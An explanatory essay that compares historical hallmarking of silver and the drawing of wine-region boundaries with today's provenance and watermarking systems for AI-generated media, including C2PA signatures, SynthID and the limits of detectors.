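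The Commons set up a committee to investigate the existing and proposed assay offices. London argued that the offices in York, Bristol and Norwich had stopped work, if they had ever started, and that it was fortunate for the public that Exeter, Chester and Newcastle marked so little. According to Gill, Newcastle was testing about 12,000 ounces a year. The committee questioned its assay master, Matthew Prior, in detail and resolved that he had run the office with "Fidelity and Skill". London came out of the inquiry worse, and even the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office concedes that its own predecessor had "committed some errors". The Company had to pay its own legal costs and those of the London trade. It also lost one of its registers of makers' marks, which Gill notes went to the committee and was never returned.

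It is still disputed whether "errors" is the right word. John Forbes's 1999 history of the London office plays down the lapses and treats them as mistakes. The Birmingham men suspected worse, and drew up questions to find out whether London silversmiths were committing fraud and whether Goldsmiths' Hall had proper methods to prevent it. In 1775 the governors of the new Birmingham office complained that London was marking spoons and buckles below standard. They considered asking Parliament for another law but gave up the idea in 1776, partly because Sheffield dropped out over the expense.

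The accusers were competitors, and Samuel Garbett, Boulton's chief ally, wrote privately in June 1773 that he did not doubt that Birmingham made buckles below standard too. Still, London had marked metal that it should have rejected. The bad spoons were enough to show that the Hall's checks had failed, but they did not show corruption, because a careless tester leaves the same stamp as a bribed one. To show corruption, the Birmingham men would have needed evidence that particular makers had benefited repeatedly.

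Parliament approved assay offices in Birmingham and Sheffield on 28 May 1773. Birmingham's opened on 31 August in three rooms at an inn, and Matthew Boulton's firm submitted the first 104 articles. Boulton was also the first to have substandard wares smashed and returned, according to Revolutionary Players' *Hallmarking and the Work of Birmingham Assay Office*.

A body of Guardians ran Birmingham's assay office, whereas the older offices belonged to goldsmiths' guilds. Garbett was eager to recruit noblemen and gentry. Today, six to nine of the 36 Guardians must have connections to the trade, according to Birmingham Assay Office's *Wardens & Guardians*.

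### Two locks on the box

Even when the assay was honest, anyone who got hold of the punch could stamp any number of convincing false marks, much as someone with a stolen signing key can forge digital records today. In 1783 the Irish Parliament wrote unusually precise rules to prevent this, for the Dublin goldsmiths and for New Geneva, a settlement then planned near Waterford for exiles from Switzerland.

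The Irish Statute Book's *Plate Assay Act, 1783* required each assay office to keep its punches in a box with two different locks. In Dublin a warden held one key and an assayer the other, and nobody could take out the punches unless both were present. At least two wardens and an assayer had to watch gold being stamped, after which the punches went straight back into the box. An assayer who stamped wares in any other way with the wardens' connivance, or who stamped wares that had not passed the test, faced a fine of £200, dismissal and a lifelong ban from the post.

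The same penalty applied to an assayer who let an outsider see a maker's design or described it to one. In 1820 the Guardians of Birmingham's assay office learned that two of the men who struck the marks had taken up embossing silver. They resolved to employ no more silver workers, because such men could study every competitor's new patterns.

Other sections dealt with base metal hidden under good gold, which surface scrapings could not detect. The office weighed suspicious gold wares in water. Base metals are less dense than gold, so an article with a hidden core takes up more room than solid gold of the same weight and seems lighter in water. If the result raised suspicion, the officers could cut the article open. The Irish Statute Book shows that if they found bad metal, they broke the article and the office kept it, although the Dublin company could waive the forfeit if the maker had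 not meant to cheat. The office also had to record the owner, date, weight and shortfall of every piece it broke, and to keep trial pieces of known purity that it had tested in public after six days' notice.

Dual control depends on the people who hold the keys. In 1849 the London wardens told the Chancellor of the Exchequer that provincial offices were marking substandard wares, and that a few manufacturers both managed these offices and supplied most of the work. They proposed abolishing the offices. William Garnett, an inspector of taxes, visited Newcastle in 1851 with two of the London wardens. He reported that the assay master had sole control of the punches during the day, and that the office kept no diet and never broke up substandard pieces.

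Christian John Reid, a Newcastle warden and leading silversmith, denied all of this before a Commons committee in 1856 and offered a list of work broken up over twenty years. He said the keys stayed at the warden's house until it was time to stamp. But he added that the stamper fetched them, and took them back afterwards if the warden was not there, so by the office's own evidence the stamper sometimes had the keys to himself.

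Reid was also hiding that Francis Somerville, Newcastle's assay master for 23 years, had been stealing tax money. Since 1784 the assay offices had collected a tax on gold and silver for the government. Makers sent in their wares with a note of the items and their weight, and paid Somerville the tax. He spent some of the money, burned the matching notes before the quarterly accounts and left those items out of the ledger. He chose notes from makers outside the goldsmiths' company, because members might inspect the books.

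His sudden death exposed a shortfall of more than £38. The goldsmiths, who had just praised his faithful service, had to repay most of the money themselves over five years. Gill compared the ledgers with surviving silver and found pieces with Newcastle's marks that were missing from the books. The pattern shows that at least two earlier assay masters had done the same.

Somerville stole from the tax collector, and nothing in this suggests that he passed bad metal. The locks, the scrapings and the breaking of wares all dealt with purity, and nobody had guarded the money as carefully. His case also casts doubt on large fines as a deterrent. He died very poor, and his employers recovered little more than £4 from his estate, so the threat of a fine of double the value of a silver tureen would not have meant much to him. The company sensibly made his successor take out a £100 insurance policy.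 Reid let the committee believe that this was an old custom and never mentioned the theft. The office stayed open until 1884, when its own goldsmiths closed it for lack of work.

### Forged punches and borrowed marks

Parliament passed a series of laws against forgers outside the office. The act of 1701 set a penalty of £500 for counterfeiting the stamps of the provincial offices or of London. In 1757 Parliament made counterfeiting hallmarks a felony punishable by death. A further act in 1844 penalised forging punches or marks, possessing fraudulent articles without good reason, and altering wares after the office had tested them. The penalty for possession meant that prosecutors no longer had to catch someone in the act of forging.

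Changing the marks was another defence. In 1739 Parliament ordered every goldsmith to destroy his old maker's punch and register a new one in a different style of lettering, partly in the hope of exposing counterfeits. In 1822 the London assay office removed the crown from its leopard mark and turned the head of its lion, without a public announcement. Historians think the office wanted to catch forgers who had not noticed the changes.

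Some forgeries from this period can still be recognized by their marks. Between about 1730 and 1750, according to the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *Antique Silver and the Law*, forgers made "soft punches" by heating a metal that melts more easily than silver and pressing it into a genuine set of marks. These punches left shallow, blurred impressions. On many pieces by Edward Feline, the maker's mark is much sharper than the official marks beside it, because a silversmith could legally own a steel punch for his own mark but not for the office's.

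Some silversmiths committed fraud with genuine marks. From 1720 to 1758 the government charged sixpence an ounce on new silver sent for testing. To avoid the tax, silversmiths cut the marks out of a small or old piece, soldered them into a large new one and sold it untested. Collectors call such pieces "duty dodgers". Doing this with a 30-ounce coffee pot saved 15 shillings in tax. Getting metal 2 pennyweight below standard past the assayer would have saved about 1s 5d on the same pot. The tax therefore made avoiding the test more than ten times as profitable as cheating in it.

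Every mark on a duty dodger is genuine, because an assay office struck it into silver that had passed a proper test. The rest of the pot may be good sterling too, but nobody tested it. Locked punch boxes and honest assayers could not prevent this, because the hallmark certified only the metal of the piece that the office had seen. Once people could move a mark to another piece, the buyer had to judge whether the two belonged together.

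A trained eye can sometimes spot marks that were moved from one object to another, though an ordinary buyer in 1730 would hardly have known to look. The assay offices struck their marks in customary places, such as in a line beside the handle of a coffee pot or in a cluster under its base, and marks taken from a small tray look wrong there. Solder around the marks, a stretched mark or a lid without marks is also suspicious, and so is a date letter older than the style of the object. For example, one coffee pot from about 1720 has marks from 1700 in its base.

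Parliament abolished the tax in 1758 because it was hard to collect, which removed the main motive for this fraud. After a new tax began in 1784, the assay offices collected payment before returning the wares and stamped them with the sovereign's head as a receipt. Later forgers moved old marks to pass off modern silver as antique. All such pieces are still illegal, even after more than 250 years, and the *Hallmarking Act 1973* also restricts alterations to hallmarked articles.

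Since 1939 a committee of dealers, scholars and curators has examined doubtful pieces for the London office. It uses X-rays to find hidden patches and analyses the alloy to see whether it is as old as the marks. If a piece breaks the law, the office usually cancels the marks before returning it.

Better tools have helped forgers too. Modern casting can copy a spoon together with its hallmark, although copies from one mould have their marks in exactly the same place, while the position of hand-struck marks varies. In the second half of the twentieth century, forgers cut steel punches good enough that their fakes sold for tens of thousands of pounds, and some fake early spoons were so convincing that they disrupted the whole market for real ones. The Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office now advises dealers not to rely on the marks alone, but to examine the wear, colour and engraving, and to check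 the piece's provenance.

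## Can an AI mark be removed, copied or forged?

A silver punch leaves the same shape on every spoon, so a forger who copies the shape can stamp anything. The digital signature in Content Credentials is different for every file, and only someone with the signer's secret key can produce it. The signature is therefore much harder to forge than a hallmark, but much easier to lose. Hidden watermarks stay with a picture longer, although the software that reads them sometimes misses a mark or finds one where there is none.

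### How a file gets its Content Credentials

When a camera that supports Content Credentials takes a picture, it first writes a list of assertions, which are statements the signer makes about the file. The standard defines 20 kinds of assertion and requires two in every record (C2PA, 2025). One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, ties the record to that particular file.

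The hard binding uses a hash, a short number that software computes from the contents of the file. A toy version would add up the brightness of all the pixels and keep the last two digits. A picture with four pixels of brightness 120, 64, 200 and 33 adds up to 417, so its toy hash is 17. Changing the 200 to 201 makes the hash 18, and the mismatch shows that the file was changed. A forger could get around the toy version by brightening one pixel and darkening another by the same amount. Real hash functions scramble the data so thoroughly that nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash.

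The camera then joins the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a long secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The claim depends on the assertions, and the hard binding depends on the picture, so the check reveals a change to any protected part.

A key does not reveal who owns it, so the record also contains a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer. Web browsers rely on the same kind of certificate to confirm that they have reached the right site. Software that checks a file, called a validator, can then take these steps:

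1. It computes the hash of the file again and compares it with the one in the record.
2. It checks the signature with the public key.
3. It traces the certificate to an authority on the trust list.
4. If the certificate has since expired, it looks for a time stamp from a trusted service showing that the signature is older than the expiry date.
5. It asks whether the authority has revoked the certificate, for instance because somebody stole the key.

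The standard recommends revocation information but does not require it. A camera without an internet connection cannot fetch a time stamp when it takes the picture, but software can add one later, as long as the certificate has not expired.

When a picture editor crops the photograph, the old hash no longer matches the file. The editing software therefore makes a new record for the new file and includes the old record as an "ingredient", so that a reader can follow the history back to the camera. If one program along the way does not support the standard, the history has a gap.

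None of these steps tests whether the assertions are true, as C2PA itself stresses.

### How software hides and finds a watermark

Software watermarks a picture by changing its pixels very slightly, in a pattern that people cannot see but a detector can read. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* describes Google's watermark, SynthID, this way. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026) reports that Google had counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos as of May 2026. OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs have agreed to use SynthID too.

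Compressing or resizing a picture can garble part of its watermark, so a detector has to accept an imperfect match. A simple watermark might carry a message of 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1. When the detector reads a picture with no watermark, each bit has an even chance of matching the message, so about 16 match by luck. If the detector requires at least 24 matches, it wrongly identifies one unmarked picture in 286 as marked. If it requires at least 30, the error rate falls to about one in eight million.

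The stricter rule misses more real marks. If compression gives each bit a one in ten chance of flipping, the detector that requires 24 matches still finds the mark in 99.7% of marked pictures, while the one that requires 30 finds it in only 37%. A longer message reduces the problem. With 128 bits, a detector that requires 96 matches would mistake fewer than one unmarked picture in a hundred million for a marked one, and would miss hardly any damaged marks. But the software would have to fit four times as many bits into the same picture without spoiling it.

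Some real detectors have far higher false-alarm rates than this. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) benchmarked openly available methods and found that the built-in detector of every version of the TrustMark watermark flagged between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images. The paper advises TrustMark users to check for the specific message they expect instead of relying on the built-in detector.

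At such rates, an alarm alone is weak evidence that a picture carries a watermark. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures, 100 of them watermarked, with a detector that flags every watermarked picture and a tenth of the others. It flags 100 watermarked pictures and 90 unmarked ones, so nearly half of its alarms are false.

### Finding a lost record

A watermark can also carry a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the file's Content Credentials. If somebody posts a screenshot without the signed record, a validator can read the number from the pixels and fetch the record.

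A fingerprint does the same job without altering the picture, so it also works for old archives that were published without watermarks. Software computes a short description of what the picture looks like and searches a registry for a similar one. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, but a good fingerprint stays nearly the same when somebody shrinks or compresses the picture.

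Each comparison has a small chance of matching the wrong picture, so a search is more likely to return a false match as the registry grows. If one comparison in ten million produces a false match, a search among 100,000 pictures returns one about 1% of the time, and a search among a million does so nearly 10% of the time. A false match attaches somebody else's history to the picture.

Kazempourradi and colleagues held fingerprints to that rate of one in ten million. The best method recognised 75.5% of altered images, and the best one with a licence suitable for commercial use recognised 65%. When the team tried watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered copies, at least one of the two traced 69% of the image copies. Adding a watermark also changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of the images no longer matched their own entries.

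### Rubbing the mark off

Content Credentials can be lost in a second, whereas polishing can take many years to wear away a hallmark. A screenshot doesn't copy the credentials, and a website that compresses uploads may remove them or break their link to the file, even if nobody intends any harm. Someone passing off an AI picture as a photograph also benefits from losing the mark, unlike the owner of a sterling spoon, who wants to keep the hallmark. Once the credentials are gone, the file looks like the billions of ordinary files that never had any.

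Watermarks survive more handling, but companies' detectors still miss some of their own products. EBU Spotlight (2026), a service of the European Broadcasting Union, surveyed the new detectors in the summer of 2026 and gave these limits:

| Detector | What it looks for | Files it accepts | Known weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID; Content Credentials in Gemini | Images, sound, video | Heavy compression or editing; a photograph of a screen |
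| OpenAI | SynthID and Content Credentials | Images, sound | Content made before OpenAI adopted the watermark |
| Meta | Meta's own watermark | Images, sound, video | Some of Meta's own images after cropping |
| TikTok | Hidden watermarks and Content Credentials | Images, video | Lost metadata, damaged watermarks, older content |

Reuters discovered in July that cropping could interfere with Meta's AI mark. Meta replied that its tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might destroy the signal. This is a serious weakness because people often crop pictures before sharing them.

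In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS tested the detectors of thirteen companies with enough users to fall under California's law, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one recognised every image made by its own company's tool. This is a strict standard, since a detector fails if it misses a single image, but detection should be easiest for a company's own images.

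A company can also present a result wrongly. In January The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether a doctored photograph posted by the White House contained SynthID, and got contradictory answers. In July the fact-checkers at Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini mixed up its results within a single chat. Google fixed the fault that month, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm the fix.

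A determined attacker is more dangerous than honest handling or honest mistakes. Kazempourradi and colleagues say their watermark tests measure whether marks survive ordinary distribution, not whether they resist attack. They also cite a mathematical proof that one type of attack can remove invisible watermarks from pixels. Marks on text are weaker still. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns that rewording can defeat every known text watermark and that short passages give a detector too little to work with.

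Public detectors also make AI marks easier to remove, because attackers can use them to check whether an attempt to damage a mark has worked. Young and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everybody. California and the EU's Code of Practice both call for free detection tools, which journalists need but forgers can also use. Hallmarks do not have this problem, because a buyer can inspect one as often as he likes without making it any easier to remove.

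### Moving a genuine mark to something else

Silversmiths dodged duty by soldering genuine marks into untested pieces. Content Credentials stop the direct equivalent, because if somebody copies the signed record from one photograph to another, the hash no longer matches and the validator rejects the file. Silver marks never had this safeguard, since a mark does not depend on the piece it is struck on.

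But the hash need not cover the whole file. The standard lets a signer leave some data out, for example so that a photographer can later delete a picture's location without invalidating the whole record. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, demonstrated the risk in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). They altered the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, which stored the location outside the protected part of the file, and a validator that C2PA had certified displayed the false location without any warning. A viewer would reasonably assume that the signature covered the location too.

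No hash ties a watermark to its content. Someone who can copy a watermark from one picture to another can direct a checker to a genuine record that belongs to different content. The copied mark may also make a real photograph look AI-generated. A silversmith would gain little by stamping "plated" on a rival's sterling spoon if buyers could have it tested, but a politician filmed taking a bribe would benefit if the video appeared to be AI-generated.

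Young and colleagues call tricks of this kind reversal attacks, because they make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. Some need no forgery. If a person uses an AI tool to alter one corner of a real photograph, the tool may truthfully mark the file as modified with AI, and viewers who see only a short label may then dismiss the whole picture. The researchers suggest that verification sites show where in the picture the edit took place and, where possible, a small copy of the original. They also recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, meaning a valid signed record or a watermark that leads back to one. They recommend fingerprints only for investigators who can examine a match by hand.

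### Signing something untrue

A perfect false hallmark requires a stolen punch, but a dishonest signer on the Content Credentials trust list can sign false assertions without stealing anything. The validator will accept the signature whether or not the assertions are true.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced files with a valid signed record that claimed a human author, although a watermark in the pixels identified the content as AI-made. Each mark passed its own test because neither test checks the other mark. A validator that looked for both could at least report the conflict. Young and colleagues propose linking the marks by including the signed record's reference number in the watermark.

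A camera can also correctly sign a misleading photograph, such as one of an AI picture on a screen. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), critics raised this problem about Apple's Reference Image mode for the iPhone 18 Pro, which signs data at the camera's sensor and works outside the C2PA system. The Dublin assayers faced a similar problem with base metal under good gold and weighed suspicious pieces in water. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a depth check that can confirm the subject was three-dimensional, not a flat screen. As of December 2026 it covers only still pictures.

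Nikon's experience in 2025 is the closest parallel to a misused punch. On 27 August the company released a signing service for its Z6 III camera, aimed mainly at news organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes what happened next. A photographer, Adam Horshack, discovered that one shooting mode let the camera sign image data it had not captured. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month Horshack got his own camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nobody had stolen the signing key. The camera signed the picture without checking its origin, like a stamper who marks metal without testing it.

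The suspension stopped Nikon from giving certificates to more cameras. Cameras that already had one could keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service, which deleted the certificate. Nikon then decided to invalidate every certificate it had issued. Its notice to customers, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, warned that credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Honest photographers lost their proof too, because the fault had existed since the service began and Nikon could not choose a date before which all signatures could be trusted.

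Revocation still improves on silver hallmarking, where a false mark from a stolen punch stays on the piece until somebody finds it and cancels it by hand. But it works only if validators check for it. PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not check by default and kept accepting Horshack's pictures. When he forced them to check, they correctly rejected the pictures. He asked the developers of one open-source tool to make the check automatic.

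Golaszewski and colleagues, who date Nikon's revocation of the certificate to November 2025, examined an AI image that a Z6 III had signed. More than six months after the revocation, Adobe's validator showed the signature as valid and another, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high confidence unless its maker builds a secure area into the hardware to protect the signing. C2PA now records a security level in each certificate, so a validator could in principle give less weight to a poorly protected device. Users would benefit only if validators showed them the difference.

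### What the security analysis of C2PA found

Golaszewski and colleagues published their wider study in April 2026. They read the specifications, tried several validators and built a formal model of the system, a mathematical description that lets researchers search systematically for ways to deceive the participants. They found only two security promises in the specifications. Claim integrity means that a validator can detect tampering with the signed record. Weak file integrity, as they call it, means that a validator can detect changes to the file outside the parts that the signer has left unprotected.

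The researchers argue that any trustworthy system also needs three more properties:

- Timestamp agreement means that the signer and the validator agree on when the signing took place.
- Validator consistency means that two approved validators with the same rules and trust lists reach the same verdict on a file.
- Strong file integrity means that a validator notices a change to any part of the file.

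They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five. They regard the underlying cryptography as sound, so a forger would need a key. But if a validator ignores revocation, they argue, somebody with a stolen key can rewrite both the record and the picture, and the validator will still accept the result. In February, according to a notice from UMBC (2026), the researchers' university, they had judged that C2PA met its limited goal of revealing tampering. That earlier judgement is reasonable for a casual reader who thinks stolen keys are rare, but it is a poor basis for a trial in which one side has a strong reason to obtain a key.

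An attacker can replace the time stamp without stealing a key or being detected, because the signature does not cover the stamp. This could do real damage, because a genuine photograph of a bombed street can mislead people if its date is wrong.

Some genuine records have also stopped working. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A hallmark struck in 1700, by contrast, is still valid. C2PA's design allows a time stamp to keep a record valid after its certificate expires. C2PA also says that content signed with certificates on its older, interim trust list will always count as valid under the old rules if the certificates were valid at the time of signing, but the Arizona file shows that a record can still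 fail.

Revocation checks are optional partly to protect privacy. If a validator queries an authority about a certificate, the authority can learn that somebody is looking at a picture from that signer. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that a validator could download the whole list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but that the specifications forbid this. Their argument is persuasive, because searching the list would protect readers' privacy better than individual queries and would also catch cases like Nikon's.

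The coalition does not seem to have answered the analysis point by point. The best indication of its position is a paper it wrote seven months earlier in response to other critics. In that paper, C2PA says that its certificates are a technology that has been in use for more than 30 years, that signers can include time stamps and proof of a certificate's status, and that a conformance programme holds products to the rules. The Maryland team objects that this programme relies largely on what firms report about themselves. C2PA adopted several of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specifications, released in January 2026, and says that it strengthened the detection of tampering. It adopted none of the rest in version 2.4, released in April.

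One of the researchers, Neal Krawetz, runs a photo forensics service and has followed C2PA critically since 2021, so he is not neutral, and neither are the companies that promote the standard. But any reader can check the study's strongest evidence by giving the same file to two validators and comparing the results. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

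### Testing again

An assay office can retest silver whose hallmark has worn away. The nearest equivalent for a picture with no surviving mark is a general AI detector, trained on large collections of AI-made content to recognise the traces that generators leave. Nvidia introduced one for video in 2026 that works on output from many companies' systems. EBU Spotlight got mixed results from the demonstration version.

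The New York Times tested a range of AI detectors in a March 2026 article, which The Star carried as *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). Many quickly identified a simple AI image, but ChatGPT did not, although it had made the image moments before. The detectors struggled more with complex pictures. Many of their makers told the newspaper that no detector could be right every time, and several said they would soon release better versions.

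New versions of a detector may help, but the generators change too. Cupellation works on a spoon of any age because silver has always been the same metal, but a detector that learned from last year's AI pictures may not recognise the traces in next year's. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 American and European policy documents. Because generators keep changing, they expect future tools to have technical limits too, and they suggest that governments also teach people that a video is not proof of what it shows.

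The files that most need a second test are often the hardest to test. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that analysis produced no reliable result in 36% of the real cases people had sent to its team of deepfake analysts, for reasons such as poor file quality or detectors trained on unrepresentative examples. Wear doesn't change the silver in a spoon, but repeated compression and forwarding permanently removes some of the evidence from a video.

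## Who decides what counts as genuine, or as AI-made?

A signature can identify who marked a file, but somebody has to decide beforehand what the mark means. This caused little trouble for silver, because an assayer can measure how far a spoon falls short of sterling. Nobody can measure how close a sparkling wine comes to being champagne, or at what point a retouched photograph becomes an AI picture. People have to choose where to draw the line, which determines who may use a valuable name or must carry an unwelcome label. Winegrowers have fought over such lines for six centuries.

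Growers around Beaune, in eastern France, objected that cheaper wine from Auxerre was selling in Paris as burgundy, but King Charles VI ruled in 1415 that both were burgundy. The king governed from Paris, where people drank both wines. Meloni and Swinnen (2018), in *Trade and Terroir*, call his ruling arguably the first clear definition of a wine region. In later disputes, the owners of well-known vineyards usually had more influence.

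### Port and its boundary stones

Port is a wine from the Douro valley in northern Portugal, strengthened with brandy. Wars between Britain and France, and low British tariffs on Portuguese wine, created a huge market for it. In 1737–46 Portugal supplied 72% of Britain's wine imports. Then the trade shrank, from about 11.76 million litres a year around 1740 to 9.84 million a decade later. The price of port fell by more than 40% between 1750 and 1755.

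The cause is not entirely clear. Growers outside the valley were selling cheaper wine as port, and dealers in England made imitation port from Turkish raisins and spirits. British merchants in Porto also blamed adulteration by the Douro growers, who had begun to colour their wine with elderberries and to add brandy during fermentation instead of afterwards.

The valley's wealthy vineyard owners lobbied the government for an official zone. The chief minister, later the Marquis of Pombal, also owned vineyards there. In 1756 he founded the Douro Company to run the zone, and two of the lobbyists became company officials, one of them its first president. Commissions then marked the zone's boundary with 335 stones.

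John Croft, a British merchant, wrote in 1787 that the line included "the vineyards only of the principal gentry and religious houses" and shut out small farmers for ever. Croft had his own interests in the trade, but Meloni and Swinnen agree that the company's statutes largely served the noble owners.

The company's tasters decided each year which port was good enough to export. The company also set minimum and maximum prices, held a monopoly on the wine trade with every country except Britain, and had the sole right to distil and sell brandy in northern Portugal. The authorities dug up vineyards outside the zone and turned the land over to corn. In 1776 Pombal banned wine exports from several other parts of the country.

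The company probably did make port better. It banned elderberries, poor brandy and blending with outside wine, and forbade growing elder trees inside the zone. Meloni and Swinnen cite many wine historians who credit these rules with raising quality, and only one who disagrees. The company's officials used the same rules to stop real fraud and to restrict their competitors, so it is hard to say how much of the restriction was necessary.

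Politics and demand influenced later changes to the boundary more than soil did. Pombal lost power in 1777. After a poor harvest in 1788, when the approved vineyards could not supply enough port, Queen Maria I "provisionally" allowed exports from other vineyards, and the extension became permanent. In 1907 the government enlarged the zone from 40,000 to 200,000 hectares, because a railway and four decades of free trade had spread port-growing far up the river. Growers further south also wanted to join. They stayed outside the zone but got the exclusive right to produce the brandy for port as compensation.

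The definition of the wine also changed. Merchants in the 1750s called it adulteration to add brandy during fermentation, but that is how producers make port today.

### Wine without fresh grapes

In nineteenth-century France, the dispute began with a wine shortage. Phylloxera, a North American aphid that kills vines by feeding on their roots, appeared there in 1863. The average harvest fell from 57.4 million hectolitres in 1863–75 to 31.7 million in 1879–92. *Phylloxera, Price Volatility and Institutional Innovation in France's Domestic Wine Markets, 1870-1911* (Simpson, 2004) describes how the trade made up the shortfall.

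Merchants imported wine, and manufacturers made it from raisins. A hundred kilos of raisins gave about 300 litres at 0.15 francs a litre, much less than real wine cost, and Paris reportedly had twenty factories. Growers also poured sugar and water over pressed grapes, pressed them again and added dye. By 1890, raisin and sugar wines made up a sixth of French wine consumption, according to official figures. The year before, Parliament had to define wine by law, and it reserved the word for drinks made from fresh grapes.

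When the vineyards recovered, the substitutes stayed on the market and prices collapsed. In 1905 the municipal laboratory in Paris took 617 samples at random and found that 500 had been doctored or adulterated. A chemist could look for dye, water or industrial alcohol, but was unlikely to detect real wine from the wrong place. In 1889 the British consul in Bordeaux estimated that about half the wine shipped from there to Britain in casks contained wine from outside the region. The merchants defended blending by saying that it kept prices and quality steady after bad harvests, and that some local wines were too weak to travel without it.

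Fraud on this scale gave the state good reason to act. But Stanziani argues in *Economic information and international networks* that the rules came from an alliance between parts of the state and particular business lobbies. In *Information, quality and legal rules* (Stanziani, 2009), he adds that the state cared more about fair trade between firms than about public health.

France's first general law against fraud, passed in 1905, let officials define the area that could use each wine name. A 1907 law made growers declare the size of their harvest and barred them from selling more than they declared. Bordeaux merchants soon accused growers of declaring far more than they had picked. An inflated declaration leaves room to sell somebody else's wine under the grower's name.

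### The line around Champagne

Champagne houses such as Moët & Chandon bought most of their grapes from small growers, then blended and bottled the wine. After 1889 producers in other parts of France could no longer call their sparkling wine champagne, but a house in Reims could still buy wine from elsewhere, bottle it in Reims and sell it as champagne. The houses' association had a voluntary code against this, but many makers of cheap champagne were not members. The association expelled Mercier over wine sent to Germany and Luxembourg for its second fermentation, but never announced the expulsion.

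Growers in the Marne, the department around Reims and Épernay, blamed outside wine for their poverty. Domestic champagne sales had jumped from 7 million to 15 million bottles in the 1900s, while the Marne's average harvest was only 19% larger than in the 1890s. But the extra 8 million bottles hold about 60,000 hectolitres, and the harvest had grown by 70,000, so the larger harvest could have covered them. By 1908 there was a real shortage, as grape production in the Marne had dropped by more than 70% in two years. Prices had not risen to make up for it, partly because some champagne houses bought elsewhere.

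The growers joined the larger houses in demanding a legal boundary. According to UMC, the houses' association today, the merchants wanted to reserve the name Champagne for wine from the Marne. The government appointed a commission to propose the boundary. It had 28 members from the Marne, 13 from the neighbouring Aisne and 12 from the Aube, further south, so the Marne had a majority. In December 1908 the government reserved the name for the Marne and the Aisne, an area of roughly 15,000 hectares.

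The Aube had belonged to the old province of Champagne, and its growers had been selling to champagne makers. The Marne growers called the Aube growers low-cost producers of inferior wine. According to figures Simpson cites, Aube vineyards gave 80 to 100 hectolitres a hectare, which sold for 20 to 25 francs a hectolitre. Marne vineyards gave 20 to 45 hectolitres a hectare, and each hectolitre cost between 53 and 144 francs to produce. The Aube growers replied that they had replanted with better, low-yielding vines after phylloxera and would go out of business without the Champagne name.

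Fortune (2015) notes that a vineyard inside such a line would be worth much more than one 100 metres away. In 1911 the quarrel turned violent, and rioters in the Marne destroyed large quantities of outside wine that merchants had brought to Reims and Épernay. The Daily Beast's *When the Right to Bottle Champagne Detonated Riots* recounts that the government sent in the army, which stationed young soldiers in the villages.

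In June 1911 the government compromised by letting the Aube and two other departments sell wine as "Champagne second zone". Aube growers did not accept second-class status, and Marne growers feared lower prices. After the First World War, opponents took Aube producers to court for using the name "Champagne" alone, but the judges sided with the producers because the Aube had belonged to the old province. A law of 1927 merged the zones into one of about 46,000 hectares, three times the 1908 area. Champagne prices had recovered by then, which may be why Marne growers resisted less.

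Being inside the boundary is still worth a great deal. *What is the Value of Terroir?*, by Swinnen, Meloni and Haeck, cites French farm statistics from 2014 showing that vineyards inside the Champagne area cost about €1 million a hectare on average, and those just outside about €13,000. Better soil may explain part of the gap, but soil does not usually change that much at an administrative border.

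### From place to method

Swinnen and colleagues tried to measure who gained from the early boundaries by comparing prices in departments that received a protected wine name between 1908 and 1911 with prices in departments that did not. In the Marne and the Aisne, the average price went from 72% above that of the comparison group to 326% above it. In Bordeaux the advantage shrank from 21% to 4%. The second Champagne zone gained nothing that the researchers could distinguish from chance. The published version, Haeck, Meloni and Swinnen's *The Value of Terroir* (2019), reports the same pattern.

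The Champagne result comes from only two departments, which suffered terrible harvests just as the rule arrived. The researchers allowed for changes in output and yield and still found a large rise, so the name probably helped. The Bordeaux boundary covered 140,000 hectares, from the famous sweet-wine district of Sauternes to drained marshes that produced poor wine, so a buyer could learn little from the name.

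Rules based on place alone also let growers inside the boundary plant heavy-cropping vines on bad land and still use the famous name. The French government handed the definitions to the courts in 1919, but most judges also specified only the area. By the late 1920s some wines with protected names came from vineyards yielding 120 to 200 hectolitres a hectare and contained only 7% alcohol. From 1931 ordinary wine faced strict production controls, and growers invented new place names to escape them.

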